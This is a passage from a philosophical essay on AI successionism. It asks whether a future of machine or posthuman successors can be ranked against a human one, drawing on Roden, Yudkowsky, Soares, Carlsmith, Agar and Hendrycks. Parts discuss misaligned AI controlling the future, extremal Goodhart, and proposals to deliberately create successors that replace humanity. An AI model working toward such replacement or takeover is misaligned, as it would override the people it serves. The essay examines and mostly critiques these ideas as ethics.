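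People could also trust the successor's own judgement. A reader's comment on *Alignment and succession* describes a successionism in which people might come to know a particular AI as compassionate, intelligent and poetic, and want the future to belong to minds like it, rather than try to maximise a formula such as one for entropy or intelligence. Such trust would be reasonable if the AI had shown good judgement about matters that people could check for themselves. Its superiority in mathematics or medicine would be weaker evidence about which future is better, because an AI with different values could reason perfectly and still favour what it happens to want. If the two futures are incomparable, even a perfectly wise and honest successor could not tell us that its future was better.

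## The case that the two futures cannot be ranked

Calling a machine future better than a human one requires comparing the two, and some philosophers doubt that people can. *Evaluating the Posthuman Future*, by the bioethicist Søren Holm (2016), concludes that assessing whether a posthuman future would be desirable is close to impossible. A posthuman is a descendant of humanity, by birth or by technology, that is no longer human, so AI successors count. In *The Disconnection Thesis*, the philosopher David Roden (2013) writes that people who might create posthumans have a duty to evaluate them but may be unable to.

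Holm starts from the transhumanists' picture of the posthuman, while Roden considers enhanced humans and uploaded minds (human minds copied onto computers) as well as AI. Both conclusions are mainly about what people can know, so a further premise is needed to show that two futures are incomparable.

### One posthuman and one human

Even comparing the welfare of one posthuman with that of one human is likely to be hard, since it is already hard to compare animals of different species. Browning (2023), in *Welfare comparisons within and across species*, describes a zoo manager who can pay for either new logs in a tank of ten lungfish or a heated rock for a lion, and wants to choose whichever raises welfare more. A keeper can often tell whether a lion is doing well by the standards of lions, or a lungfish by the standards of lungfish, but it is much harder to tell which is better off when both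 are thriving.

Imagining what it would be like to live each life does not show which is preferable. Someone who imagines being a lion tends to imagine a human mind in a lion's body, bored by the long hours of sleep and perhaps sorry for its prey. The lion feels no pity and no boredom of that kind. If the person strips out everything human, they no longer have a point of view from which to compare the lion's life with any other. People can at least watch lions, so imagining a posthuman's life would be even harder.

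Observation has its limits too, which Browning illustrates with two otters she used to work with, Paddy and Sneezy. Suppose keepers give each otter some crayfish and measure its calls and heart rate, and Paddy's combined response comes to 200 while Sneezy's comes to 100. Paddy may enjoy the crayfish more, or Sneezy may enjoy them just as much and show it less, and we can't tell which from the measurements. The different scales wouldn't be a problem if we could convert between them, as we do with inches and centimetres, but Browning thinks we lack the conversion formula.

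On this diagnosis, the lion and the lungfish have a ranking, but we don't know what it is. Browning takes welfare to consist of pleasant and unpleasant experience, and one animal's experience could be better than the other's even if no one can find out. Some philosophers even propose a way to compare welfare across species. In *Capacity for Welfare across Species*, Višak (2022) argues that animals of different species have the same capacity for welfare despite their different cognitive capacities. If that is right, a lion doing as well as a lion can and a lungfish doing as well as a lungfish can would be equally well off.

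A machine's welfare is harder to judge from its behavior than an animal's. Browning sets aside the possibility that an animal shows every sign of pleasure while it suffers, because an animal that approached what it hated would be unlikely to survive. That is a good reason in the case of animals, which evolved, but it doesn't apply to a mind that engineers designed. Engineers could build a machine that praised its own life in every conversation, whatever its life was like. People might then not know whether the machine's life was good or bad, let alone how good.

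If welfare were relative to a form of life, a lion would do well just by living as a healthy lion lives, and a lungfish by living as a healthy lungfish lives. No single standard would then cover both animals, and learning more about their experiences would not help us compare them. But this theory of welfare needs a defence, and it fits badly with some easy judgements, such as that a lungfish dying slowly of an infection is worse off than a healthy lion asleep in the shade.

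Doubts about comparing such different lives weaken Shiller's proposal least, because its successors are designed to love, work and make friends. They resemble us more than a lion resembles a lungfish, although someone could still doubt that they feel anything. The doubts are a much bigger problem for Faggella's hope for kinds of value that humans could never imagine.

### Adding up a whole population

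Even a reliable way to compare individuals' welfare would not be enough to rank two futures. If every posthuman were better off than every human, a future with one billion posthumans could still be worse than one with ten billion humans, depending on how much better off each posthuman was and how much numbers matter. Ranking the futures therefore also requires a common scale for adding up the welfare of different kinds of mind. A posthuman future might contain unaltered humans, enhanced humans, uploaded minds and several sorts of machine, and each kind's welfare would need its own conversion to that scale.

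Summing value is difficult even when all the minds are of the same kind. Suppose that engineers ran 100 exact copies of one machine civilisation. Together the copies might be 100 times better than one, if each adds as much value as the one before. They might be 10 times better, if total value grows with the square root of the number of copies, so that each further copy adds less than the last. Or they might be no better at all, if a universe is good because of the variety of lives and achievements in it, since an exact repeat adds no variety.

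On all three answers, 100 copies are at least as good as one, so this example does not show a failure of ranking. The answers conflict when the 100 copies are compared with a different kind of world. Suppose one copy is worth 1 and a single human world is worth 20. Simple addition ranks the 100 copies higher, by 100 to 20. The square-root rule ranks the human world higher, by 20 to 10, and so does the rule on which copies add nothing, by 20 to 1. These rankings stay the same if the human world is worth 21 instead.

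Whether the two futures are incomparable depends on whether one rule is correct or all of them are admissible. If one is correct and nobody knows which, the futures have a ranking that we don't know. If all are admissible, the copies and the human world are incomparable in the same way as the graduate's two careers. To establish that, someone would have to show that no further argument could eliminate the rival rules. Present disagreement among philosophers doesn't show this, because a hard question about how to count populations can still have an answer. Holm's conclusion that assessing the posthuman future is close to impossible doesn't show it either, because it concerns the limits of the people doing the assessing.

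### Unknowable and good

In 1993 the computer scientist Vernor Vinge argued that a technology for creating minds more intelligent than ours would end human control of the planet. Such minds could use the technology to create still more intelligent ones, and so on, until our models no longer described the world. Vinge called this point the singularity.

Someone who looks forward to a singularity might say both that nobody can know what will follow it and that what follows will be good. These views are hard to hold together, because if the future after a singularity is entirely unknowable, she has no grounds for calling it good. If she does have grounds, she should be able to say what they are.

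She has a partial reply. A novice cannot predict a grandmaster's moves but can predict that the grandmaster will win, because the novice knows the grandmaster is trying to win. Similarly, someone could be unable to say what a superhuman mind would do with the world and still expect the result to be good. But this works only if people know that the mind is trying to bring about something good, and it is hard to see how anyone could know that about a mind whose aims humans cannot conceive of.

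Anyone who thinks the future after a singularity is unknowable also has no grounds for calling it bad. The argument removes one reason to welcome such a future but gives no reason to oppose it. It leaves open whether that future would in fact be far better or far worse than ours.

### The disconnection thesis

Vinge's scenario is one way posthumans might arise, and Roden wants an account that also covers the others. His account, speculative posthumanism, is the claim that descendants of current humans could cease to be human through a history of technical alteration. This is a claim about what is possible, while transhumanists make the ethical claim that people should use technology to enhance capacities such as intelligence and empathy. In *Disconnection at the Limit*, Roden (2018) calls confusing the two claims an "egregious mistake".

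He then has to say when a descendant stops being human. People depend on their tools and institutions, which in turn depend on people. People aren't born able to multiply very large numbers, for instance, but they can do it with written numerals and a method learned at school. Roden calls this network of people, languages, laws, cities and machines the Wide Human. It also includes toothbrushes and pet pigs. According to his disconnection thesis, a descendant of the Wide Human is posthuman if and only if technical alteration has taken it out of the network, or it descends from something that left in this way. To leave, it must be able to keep itself going and reproduce without the network. Roden noted in 2013 that the AI systems of the time did not qualify, because people had to build, maintain and power them.

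This definition does not imply that posthumans would be hard to evaluate. A machine civilisation could leave the network and still enjoy friendship and music. The name of the thesis can mislead, because Roden's earlier abstract, *Speculative Posthumanism and The Disconnection Thesis*, used it for the much stronger possibility that posthuman lives would be "value incommensurate or cognitively inaccessible for humans". Radical strangeness may not require disconnection either. *The King of Weird Futures*, a blog review of Roden's 2014 book, objects that the most disruptive changes seem more likely to come from inside the Wide Human, which has far more leverage than any isolated enclave.

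Roden also keeps value judgements out of his definition of a posthuman. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a posthuman as a being with at least one central capacity, such as cognition or healthy lifespan, that greatly exceeds what any current human could reach without new technology. Roden thinks this leaves out posthumans who gain in some ways and lose in others. The Borg in *Star Trek*, for example, have great collective powers because each member has lost its own capacity to reflect and act. Roden also imagines people who come to think together in a shared medium without words. They might no longer have beliefs that a sentence could express, such as that snow is white, but they would have gained a form of thought we have no concept for.

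Like the graduate's choice between careers, this example involves a gain in one respect and a loss in another. Someone could begin an argument for incomparability by claiming that several ways of weighing the loss against the gain are admissible, but Roden does not. He uses the example to avoid assuming that humans and posthumans share a measure of value, which is different from arguing that they don't.

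Roden rejects one method of ranking the futures, which is to list the components of a human essence and ask which of them each kind of posthuman would lack. By this method, posthumans incapable of moral deliberation would have lost something of great importance. Roden doubts that there is a human essence. Essential properties seem to play no part in the best scientific explanations of how species arise, and he thinks a species is better understood as a large, scattered individual with a history. But even if there is no human essence, losing moral deliberation could be bad in the same way as going blind, which deprives a person of something valuable although sight is not essential to being human.

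### The posthuman impasse

People who develop technologies that might lead to posthumans can either account for that prospect or discount it. To account for it is to assess whether helping to create posthumans would be good or bad. To discount it is to consider only the effects on humans and their modestly enhanced relatives. Roden thinks discounting is irresponsible, because our actions would have helped to produce the posthumans and the stakes would be very high. Accounting therefore seems to be a duty, but it may be impossible if posthumans are different enough from us. He calls this the posthuman impasse. In the earlier *Deconstruction and Excision in Philosophical Posthumanism* (2010), Roden put the problem more starkly, writing that transhumanists are under an obligation "to evaluate the unevaluable".

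Roden illustrates the difficulty with Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando*, in which software agents run an economy too fast for anyone with a personal consciousness to keep up, and grind inhabited planets into more productive material. Readers know this is dreadful because Stross wrote it that way, but people who met real posthumans would have no author to tell them whether the posthumans' world was dreadful. Roden therefore warns against assuming that a world with posthumans but no humans would be worse than one with humans but no posthumans.

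The impasse has several sources, and they support different conclusions. One is that posthumans might be so intelligent, or have such unfamiliar experiences, that we could not imagine their lives. A review of *Posthuman Life* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews compares this to Thomas Nagel's point that there is something it is like to be a bat, but humans have no access to it. In this case the ranking is unknown, because a life we can't imagine may still be worth living, and may be better than ours.

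Another source is the possibility of minds without a self. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger argues that our sense of being a subject depends on having senses and limbs within a single body. A swarm of many mobile processors might have experiences that belong to no one in particular. Roden suggests that such an entity might be unable to experience itself as having a life that could go better or worse for it. He also points out that liberals value autonomy, the capacity to form and revise a conception of the good, and that a mind without a self might have no use for the idea.

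If welfare requires a subject whose life goes well or badly, it does not apply to the swarm, so the two futures lack a common standard here. This conclusion is limited to welfare and autonomy. Someone could still compare the futures by overall goodness, and might judge a universe of experience without selves to be empty or magnificent. Some familiar standards may also apply without a self. If the swarm's experiences included pain, many people would think the pain was bad even if it belonged to no one.

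Roden's remaining argument is that disconnections would be diachronically emergent, meaning that nobody could infer their results from the starting conditions until the process had run its course. This is again a claim about prediction, so it would show that the ranking is unknown, not that none exists. Roden says that this kind of emergence has no implications for how alien posthumans would be.

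Roden even argues that posthumans need not be beyond human understanding in principle. They would be only if human thought had a fixed limit, and he sees no reason to believe in such a limit if there is no human essence. The technology that produced posthumans might also produce go-betweens, such as thinkers fluent in both language and the wordless medium. Roden concludes that "there is no basis for concluding that posthumans would be beyond evaluation". Someone who accepts this conclusion but believes that human and posthuman futures are incomparable would have to explain what the evaluation would find.

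Nobody has a duty to do the impossible, so people who cannot assess posthumans have no duty to assess them, but that doesn't entitle them to ignore the matter. A chemist who cannot test whether a compound is toxic has no duty to test it, but she can decline to release it. Roden considers this response under the heading of precaution, after presenting his own solution.

### Making posthumans in order to judge them

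Roden's solution starts from the impossibility of prediction. Nobody can evaluate a disconnection in advance, but people may be better able to do so once it has happened. Anyone with an interest in evaluating posthumans therefore has an interest in creating the conditions for evaluation, and so in making posthumans or becoming posthuman themselves. In the earlier abstract, Roden preferred becoming posthuman to watching, because those who change can help shape what they become. He added that anything short of a commitment to engineering posthumans "involves an uninformed rejection" of the value of posthuman life.

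A critic can object to creating posthumans by citing the precautionary principle, which puts the burden of proof on those who propose an activity that might cause extensive harm. Roden answers that a version strict enough to forbid everything with uncertain long-term effects would forbid almost every decision about technology, including the decision to give a technology up. A reasonable version would require some evidence of possible harm before anyone took precautions. But if disconnections are emergent, that evidence will appear only when a disconnection is about to begin. He compares today's forecasters to people in the nineteenth century, who could not have foreseen the computer industry from the formal logic of Boole and Frege. He concludes that seeking to create posthumans is compatible with reasonable caution.

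The comparison with Boole works well for research whose uses are remote, but much less well for successionists, who propose to deliberately hand the world to a particular kind of successor. They don't need to forecast which obscure branch of mathematics might one day matter. Even if the danger became visible only late, people could watch for it without trying to bring it about.

The larger problem is that Roden recommends the act whose value is in question. Someone who wonders whether a mushroom is poisonous could find out by eating it, but she has to weigh her interest in knowing against her interest in not being poisoned. Roden grants that some disconnections could lead to the rapid extinction of all humans. So the value of the information is only one consideration, and it counts for little if the people who wanted to know do not survive to use it.

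Curiosity also gives no reason to favour posthumans over humans. What humanity would become over the next million years is unknown too, and the only way to see it is to let it happen. If posthumans would replace us, only one of these futures can happen, and curiosity is as much a reason for preserving humanity as for succession.

Meeting one posthuman civilisation might also teach us very little about others. People who have watched an emergent process run can predict later processes of the same type, but Roden stresses that disconnections could come from technologies with almost nothing in common.

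People who became posthuman might also acquire new standards along with their new capacities, and it would then be hard to tell whether their approval of the result was just an effect of the change. Roden recognised this by 2018, when he wrote that "we cannot deliberate on becoming posthuman without pre-empting our deliberation". Choosing to become posthuman would change who takes part in the decision, so no political process could settle the matter in advance. He still held that people can evaluate posthuman prospects only by bringing them about.

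In the same paper, Roden describes hyperplastic agents, which could make arbitrarily fine changes to their own structure and remain able to do so. If mental states cannot be inferred from physical ones, such an agent could not predict what it would believe or want after altering itself, and would have no use for ideas like belief and desire. Humans might fail to recognise it as an agent at all. Roden allows that significant hyperplasticity may be impossible in worlds like ours. But if it is possible, the proposed escape fails in exactly the cases that are supposed to require it, because people cannot evaluate an agent they cannot recognise.

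The 2010 paper contains a more modest version of the proposal. Roden says that judging posthumans becomes possible if we are "already engaged in becoming just a little posthuman", through means such as testing enhancement technologies, creating new forms of art, and doing imaginative work in philosophy and literature. This version is much easier to defend, because people could try small changes, compare notes with those who had not changed, and stop if the results were bad. But what they learned would be most reliable about lives close to our own, and the impasse concerns lives very different from ours.

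The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews piece calls the optimism of Roden's conclusion somewhat surprising after the dangers raised in the earlier chapters. *The King of Weird Futures* criticizes the book for giving little guidance on existential risks, which could prevent a posthuman future as well as a human one. It also proposes that any posthumans we create should suffer less than we do, a test people can already apply. In the earlier abstract, Roden argued that precaution makes sense only where people know the worst case, and that with posthumans they don't. But people know some very bad cases well enough to want to avoid them, such as a world full of suffering or a world with no minds.

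His solution, creating posthumans, also shows that he has a failure of knowledge in mind. Creating them could help us learn which future is better, if one is, or whether a familiar standard applies to posthumans. If the futures were incomparable, there would be no ranking to discover.

### What would make the futures incomparable

To establish incomparability, someone would have to give a reason to think that the two futures cannot be ranked even when all the facts are known. They could do this by showing that several ways of weighing human goods against posthuman goods remain admissible however long people reflect, and that these weightings disagree about which future is better, even after either future is slightly improved. They would then have to answer Broome, who would call such a case vague, and Chang, who would call it parity.

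Holm's conclusion about assessment does not amount to this premise, and Roden does not supply it either. He gives many reasons to expect ignorance, but a complete ranking could exist without our knowing it. His most extreme cases even count against incomparability. The stranger a posthuman mind is, the more likely a standard such as welfare does not apply to it, and two things can be incomparable in welfare only if both have welfare.

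*Increasingly vague interpersonal welfare comparisons*, an online essay, contains a premise closer to the required kind. If two brains are identical, we can match their states, and comparing their welfare is no harder than comparing one person's welfare at two times. According to the essay, the range of reasonable comparisons widens as brains become less alike, and it may have no bounds for very different minds. On this view the comparisons themselves are vague, so learning more about the two minds would not necessarily make the comparisons precise.

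Suppose that a human future contains 100 units of welfare on a human scale, a machine future contains 60 units on a machine scale, and any exchange rate from 0.5 to 4 human units per machine unit is reasonable. The machine future is then worth between 30 and 240 human units. It is better than the human future at rates above about 1.67 and worse at rates below that. Even with one more machine unit, it would still be better at some reasonable rates and worse at others. If the range of rates only reflects what scientists have yet to learn, one future may well be better, and research could reveal which. But if every rate in the range would be equally good even once all the facts were known, research will not help to rank the two futures.

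This premise would support Broome's vagueness more directly than Raz's incomparability, and it would still allow many futures to be ranked. A machine future with 300 units would beat the human one by 150 to 100 even at the lowest rate. If the rate had no bounds, no amount of machine welfare would outweigh the 100 human units at every rate. But a machine future with more misery than happiness would still be worse than the human one, because its total would be negative at every positive rate.

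## The case that human values can rank the futures

Some writers deny that ranking futures requires a neutral scale for weighing human welfare against machine welfare. On their view, people who ask which future is better mean better by their own values, as they do when they judge a school or a marriage. These writers have in mind the values people would hold after suitable reflection, with better information and more time, which may differ from what they want today.

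This gives us a standard that covers both futures, but the graduate had a standard that covered both careers and still found neither better. Anyone who holds this view therefore needs a further reason to think that human values rank one future above the other.

### The fragility of value

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile* that a future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless it is shaped by something that inherits human morals and "metamorals" reliably and in detail. Metamorals are roughly the standards people use to criticise and revise their morals.

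Yudkowsky supports this by imagining minds that lack a single component of human value. One lacks boredom, the desire not to keep doing the same thing. It might find one highly optimised experience and replay it until the end of time. Another wants the feelings people most enjoy but doesn't care whether those feelings are about anything real. It feels that it has made an important discovery or helped a friend, but it has done neither. He also imagines a mind that values everything we value except subjective experience, so that it makes real discoveries and nobody is there to enjoy them. He admits that he doesn't know whether such a mind is possible. Some components of value could disappear without ruining the future, he says, but losing any one of several others would ruin it.

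Yudkowsky gives no formula, but his cases fit multiplication better than addition. Suppose we score each future from 0 to 1 for variety, contact with reality and consciousness. The human future scores 0.7 on all three, while the machine future scores 1, 1 and 0. If we add the scores, the totals are close, at 2.1 and 2. If we multiply them, the human future scores 0.343 and the machine future scores 0. Weights in a product are exponents, and zero raised to any positive power is zero, so the human future ranks higher under any weighting that counts consciousness.

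The result changes if the machine future scores 0.1 for consciousness instead of 0. If the weights sum to 1, the human future scores 0.7 overall whatever the weights are, and the machine future beats it whenever consciousness has a weight below about 0.15. The fragility argument is therefore strongest against futures that have lost some crucial good almost entirely, and much weaker against a machine civilisation that has somewhat less of what we value and a great deal of something new.

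Yudkowsky argues that boredom is not a universal feature of intelligence, and that a superintelligence without it would not see endless repetition as a mistake. A system with a fixed goal has to explore for a while, because it can't know in advance which option serves the goal best. Once further searching is likely to achieve less than repeating the best option it has found, the efficient course is to repeat that option. Humans want novelty for its own sake, which Yudkowsky attributes to the particular way we evolved.

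Yudkowsky makes a similar point about moral progress. Someone may want the future to improve on human morality, but a change counts as an improvement only by some criterion, and he says this criterion "would be physically represented in our brains, and our brains alone". People who call themselves cosmopolitan and welcome any kind of mind still prefer conscious beings with varied and enjoyable lives to a universe of paperclips. That preference is as much a product of human history as a taste for music. Faggella's hope for undreamt-of forms of value also reflects human values, because a mind that cared only about paperclips would not share it.

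Yudkowsky's phrase "our brains alone" may be too strong now. He wrote it long before engineers trained AI systems on enormous amounts of human writing, and such systems may well represent much of the criterion. But a system can represent human values accurately without acting on them, just as a good novelist can represent a murderer's values without acting on those.

A machine could judge the two futures by its own values. A paperclip maximiser, for example, would find too few paperclips in human civilisation. Yudkowsky answers that the maximiser just chooses whatever leads to the most paperclips. It makes no claim about which future is better, so it doesn't contradict people who say that theirs is. People deciding whether to hand over the world are asking which future is better, and knowing which one contains more paperclips doesn't help them.

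This reply works well against an AI that values only paperclips, but less well against a successor that understands what people mean by "better", claims its own future is better in that sense, and offers arguments. If its arguments appeal to values we would hold on reflection, we should listen, and we would still be judging by our own standard. If they appeal to values we would reject on reflection, Yudkowsky would say they give us no reason to agree. A moral realist, who thinks some things are good whatever anyone values, would object that we might be wrong.

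### Welcoming strange minds

Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, argues that judging futures by human values is compatible with wanting a very strange future, even though such judgments can sound like a refined form of prejudice. He hopes that people will create conscious minds in silicon with their own desires and joys, and that our descendants will meet aliens who strain our conception of what is good. He expects that in the long run we should dramatically improve our brains or replace ourselves with an entirely new kind of mind. He also thinks it would be a tragedy if humanity never built a superintelligence. But he fears that the AI systems people are likely to build by default would produce none of these things.

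Soares distinguishes who holds a value from whom it concerns. A citizen can oppose nationalism even though she learned to oppose it in a particular nation. Similarly, a human being can care about every conscious creature, including those that don't care about her. Soares imagines ant-people who would gladly kill us and lay eggs in our corpses, and who trade with us only because we are well defended. He would still be glad they existed. But suppose they were about to wipe out a gentler species, the Fuzzies, on a planet in their own territory. Soares thinks a good cosmopolitan would bargain for the Fuzzies' lives, and would not weaken her compassion to match the ant-people's indifference.

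In his view, welcoming different minds does not mean treating all their goals as equally good. He tentatively ranks four futures. The best is one in which superintelligent AI helps people achieve what they would want on reflection. Next is a future of unassisted humans, then one controlled by a randomly chosen alien species, and last one controlled by a misaligned AI. He suspects that a great deal of value is lost at each step. He says the order is a guess, and it depends partly on how many alien species are conscious, about which he is very unsure.

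Soares even uses human values to judge how much people should give up for fairness. If humanity controlled three times as many stars as an alien neighbour, it could make their shares equal by giving the neighbour a third of its own. He thinks people value fairness a great deal, but probably not enough to justify the gift, because he expects that the aliens would usually use those stars to create much less of what people value.

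Moral realists will ask why human reflection should have the last word. Soares denies that any system of values exists independently of minds, and adds that finding one would not settle anything. If the sand on a distant planet happened to spell out goals in Morse code, nobody would have a reason to adopt them. This argument is weaker against realists, who think that moral truths, unlike patterns in sand, are themselves reasons.

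His account also leaves a large gap in the middle of the ranking. He imagines a wide range of strange civilisations between creatures much like us and mindless makers of paperclips, and he regards their value as an open question for philosophy. On further reflection, we might be able to rank every one of them against a human future, or we might find several admissible ways to weigh their goods against ours, as in the case of the graduate's careers. Giving up the neutral standpoint does not settle which would happen.

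### Whose human values?

In *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) worries that the fragility argument proves too much, because it may count against other humans as well as AIs.

He begins with the closest thing he has found to a formal argument for fragility. Suppose that an AI's goals match my values well in ordinary cases. A modest search for options that serve those goals will find options I like too. A very powerful search covers far more possibilities, including many unlike the cases where the goals matched my values. If the match breaks down there, the option that best serves the AI's goals may be no better, by my values, than a random arrangement of matter, which is worth practically nothing to me. Writers on AI safety call this problem extremal Goodhart, after Goodhart's law about measures that fail once people use them as targets.

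Carlsmith doesn't think the argument is airtight, because its defenders would have to say more about when and why the match breaks down. He also reports the researcher Katja Grace's objection that we could equally call human faces fragile, since a face without a nose hardly looks like a face. But AI systems that learn from photographs produce convincing faces and almost never leave out the nose. Whether a system that learned from human behaviour would leave out boredom is partly an empirical question, which thought experiments about missing components cannot answer.

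If the argument works, it applies to humans as well as machines. Some of Carlsmith's friends would accept endless repetition of the best experience, or a life of bliss inside an experience machine. By Yudkowsky's standards, their ideal futures contain almost nothing of value. Carlsmith borrows an image from the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral theories to train lines that share a track through the city centre and then split towards opposite ends of the region. Nearly all moral theories condemn stealing from the poor. But classical utilitarians, who want the most happiness possible, would fill the universe with bliss, whereas negative utilitarians, who want only to reduce suffering, might prefer it empty. Even two classical utilitarians could define perfect pleasure slightly differently and find each other's universe nearly worthless.

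People might come to agree if they all reflected for long enough, but Carlsmith calls this a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". Yudkowsky and Soares expect reflection to take an AI in any of countless directions, because consistency alone does little to guide it. Carlsmith sees no obvious reason why human reflection would be different. People's values start closer to each other's than to a machine's, but nobody has shown that they start close enough to end up agreeing. Someone who followed this argument to its end could trust only her present self, since reading a book or falling in love might change her values slightly. Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion. He thinks a great many people would create something far better than paperclips if they had the power.

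His doubts still create a problem for the claim that human values rank the futures. If people's values differ even after reflection, there are many human rankings instead of one. We could follow Sen and keep only the judgements on which all the rankings agree, but that would leave little. Most people would rank a flourishing human civilisation above a universe of paperclips, but a strict negative utilitarian might not, because the paperclip universe contains no suffering. Some of Carlsmith's friends would rank a machine future of endless identical bliss above the human future, while Yudkowsky would rank it far below. If people could reasonably hold any of these positions after reflection, there is no ranking of those two futures that all humans must accept.

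Carlsmith suspects that the trouble comes from asking how good the universe would be if one agent took complete control and rearranged everything to suit itself. We don't normally need to trust our neighbours with that much power, because checks and balances stop any of them from ruling the rest of us. A reader of his essay gave population growth as an example. It adds people who don't share my values and reduces my share of power, yet I am probably better off among eight billion people than I would be among 800 million. The reader suggested that adding AI systems to the world might be similar, provided that they weren't warlike and didn't unite against humans.

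A choice between human rule and machine rule leaves out a future in which neither side controls everything. But sharing power does not make the parties' goals worthwhile. Carlsmith imagines a world in which rival machines make staples and thumbtacks, and doubts that it would be much better than a world of paperclips. People who cared about other things would need enough power to protect those things.

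### Agar and the values of a species

The philosopher Nicholas Agar ties values to species membership, which would give humans a shared point of view even when they disagree. In *Humanity's End* (2010), he argues against radical enhancement, meaning changes that take human capacities far beyond their current potential. He does not oppose all enhancement. As Bronstein points out in *Book review* (2010), Agar had earlier defended parents' freedom to enhance their future children, so long as the changes enriched the children's life plans.

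Agar calls his position species-relativism. According to the passage quoted in Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Species-Relativist Argument* (2011), "experiences and ways of existing properly valued by members of one species" may have no value for members of another. The word "properly" implies that members of each species are right to value their own way of life. Agar allows that species can share some values, such as the avoidance of pain. He thinks species-relativism is easier to defend than cultural relativism because biology separates species more deeply than custom separates cultures.

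*From Humanity to Posthumanity* (Falao, 2016), a master's thesis about Agar's book, retells his story of Johnny, a ten-year-old who loves model aeroplanes and a girl called Mandy. Thirty years later, Johnny will probably have lost interest in both. Agar fears that a large increase in intelligence would similarly make adults lose interest in their marriages, work and causes. He also gives an example from sport. A car can beat a champion over 1,500 metres, but people still prefer to watch human runners, partly because they can imagine running as the athletes do. They would find it harder to identify with a posthuman runner, however fast.

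The philosopher Mark Walker objected that if a pill could keep a child at the mental age of ten for life, Agar's concern for existing attachments would seem to count in favour of giving the child the pill. Agar replied that children learn early on that childhood is temporary and expect to outgrow their interests, while adults don't think of their commitments that way. His reply explains why we feel differently about outgrowing childhood interests and outgrowing adult commitments, but it doesn't show that adults are right to expect their commitments to last.

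Falao accuses Agar of arguing in a circle. On his reading, Agar starts from the fact that we are human, adds that radical enhancement would take away experiences that humans value, and concludes that we should remain human. Falao thinks this conclusion repeats the starting point, because Agar never says what makes human experience preferable. A posthuman could use similar reasoning to defend posthuman life.

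The charge of circularity seems too strong. The conclusion, "we should remain human", makes a claim about what we ought to do that is not in the premise, "we are human". The argument is incomplete, and Philosophical Disquisitions supplies a premise that would complete it, that humans should pursue what promotes or honours their own values. The completed argument isn't circular, but much of the dispute is then about whether the added premise is true. The blog also points out that someone could accept that posthuman life lacks value from the human perspective and still ask why we shouldn't move to a perspective from which it has value.

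Agar can accept that a posthuman could argue in the same way, because species-relativism implies that humans and posthumans are each right to prefer their own kind of life. But he then has to give up any claim that human life is better without qualification, and he sometimes seems to do so. Falao reports that Agar distinguishes universal values, such as the elimination of horrible diseases, from local ones, such as a parent's special concern for her own child. Agar treats attachment to humanity as local, and says a person might prefer humanity even if posthumanity were objectively superior. If so, we can't infer from the preference which future is better.

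Nick Bostrom argues that some ordinary human values favour becoming posthuman. Most of us would like to stay healthy, for instance, and people who never fell ill might live for about a thousand years. If he is right, there are reasons based on human values both for and against becoming posthuman, and a defender of species-relativism would have to weigh them.

The argument also goes from saying that something "may" lack value to saying that we should reject it. Agar justifies this step with the precautionary principle, but Philosophical Disquisitions objects that he has to say how bad the harm must be, how strong the evidence for it must be, and what we should do in response. There is at least no dispute that AI successors would be nonhuman. It is harder to explain why a boundary between species should also be a moral boundary, especially if a successor shared more of our interests than Johnny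 at forty shares with Johnny at ten.

### Preferring one's own kind

*Why I am not a successionist* rests its whole case on Agar's comparison with parents and children. Its author agrees that a definition of value that counts only biological humans would be hard to justify, but objects to replacement because they prefer their own kind. They prefer their relatives to strangers with similar traits, and would not sterilise or kill those relatives to make room for smarter, kinder and happier people. The author complains that successionists deny this preference altogether.

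This is partiality, which means giving special weight to one's own people or kind without claiming that they are better. Someone partial to humanity doesn't have to rank the futures, because partiality would give her a reason to refuse the machine future whether it was better, worse or incomparable. She could believe that Shiller's successors would live better than we do and still refuse to make way for them, as a father can admit that another child is cleverer than his daughter without wanting to swap them.

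Shiller regards such an attachment as a bias, like favouring one's own race. One of the essay's readers similarly objected that biology giving us a preference doesn't show that we should act on it. He wrote that he has an inborn urge to hurt people who oppose him, and works hard to suppress it. Another reader replied that an urge to hurt people sabotages our other aims, whereas a preference for our own kind need not. The first reader answered that this preference does conflict with his wish to spread joy and variety, because a world full of humans might leave no room for conscious machines.

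Neither example settles whether attachment to humanity is more like love of family or more like racism. Racism is wrong partly because it leads people to deny others what they are owed. Someone who declines to create a new population of machines takes nothing from any existing mind, so her partiality is easier to defend than a refusal to hire people of another race. It would be much harder to defend if conscious machines already existed and she wanted to destroy them or deny them any share of the world's resources. The case for partiality also depends on how people feel after reflection. One of the essay's readers thought most people might eventually endorse some form of successionism, in which case partiality would give them little reason to resist it.

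Machines could be partial to machines, and the essay's argument is compatible with that. According to the essay, it would be odd to expect other people to prefer someone else's family to their own. Two parents can each favour their own child without either being mistaken, so machines' partiality to machines wouldn't undermine humans' partiality to humans. But if both sides are partial, partiality cannot resolve a conflict between them. If humans and machines both wanted the whole Earth, they would need a principle of fairness that didn't depend on whose side they were on.

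### Eigenism

Partiality raises the question of how much extra weight to give those close to us, since even a devoted parent would not let a million strangers die to spare her child a headache. *Eigenism* (Hendrycks, 2026) proposes a formula for this. Each agent should maximise the sum of c × w over all individuals, where w is an individual's wellbeing and c is how connected that individual is to the agent's own "pattern". The pattern consists of the memories, values, relationships and other things that make up who the agent is.

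At the extremes, an egoist sets c at 1 for herself and 0 for everyone else, while a utilitarian sets it at the same level for everyone. Hendrycks wants something in between, and suggests a method based on the Shapley value, which economists use to divide credit among people who produce something together. We can picture a pattern as a collection of tiles, each a piece of information. If only a woman and her husband remember a conversation, each gets half the credit for that tile. If a billion people speak her language, each gets a billionth. The shares of all existing carriers add up to 1.

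A community has a pattern too, made up of its laws, its history and the trust among its members. Hendrycks asks whether the mayor of Chicago should sell the city's parks to pay for a supercomputer that feels euphoria thousands of times more intense than any human pleasure. A utilitarian might have to say yes, but Hendrycks thinks the sale would betray the people whose shared life the mayor is supposed to protect. His view resembles the conservatism of G. A. Cohen, who thought we have reason to keep an existing valuable thing even when something more valuable could replace it.

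Hendrycks applies his formula to a version of Derek Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion, in which a hundred trillion AIs with lives barely worth living replace a billion flourishing humans. Simply adding up welfare can favour the AIs because there are so many of them. Under Hendrycks's formula, their numbers hardly matter, because the AIs would have only widely shared things in common with us, such as language and general knowledge, and each new AI would get a smaller share of the same limited credit.

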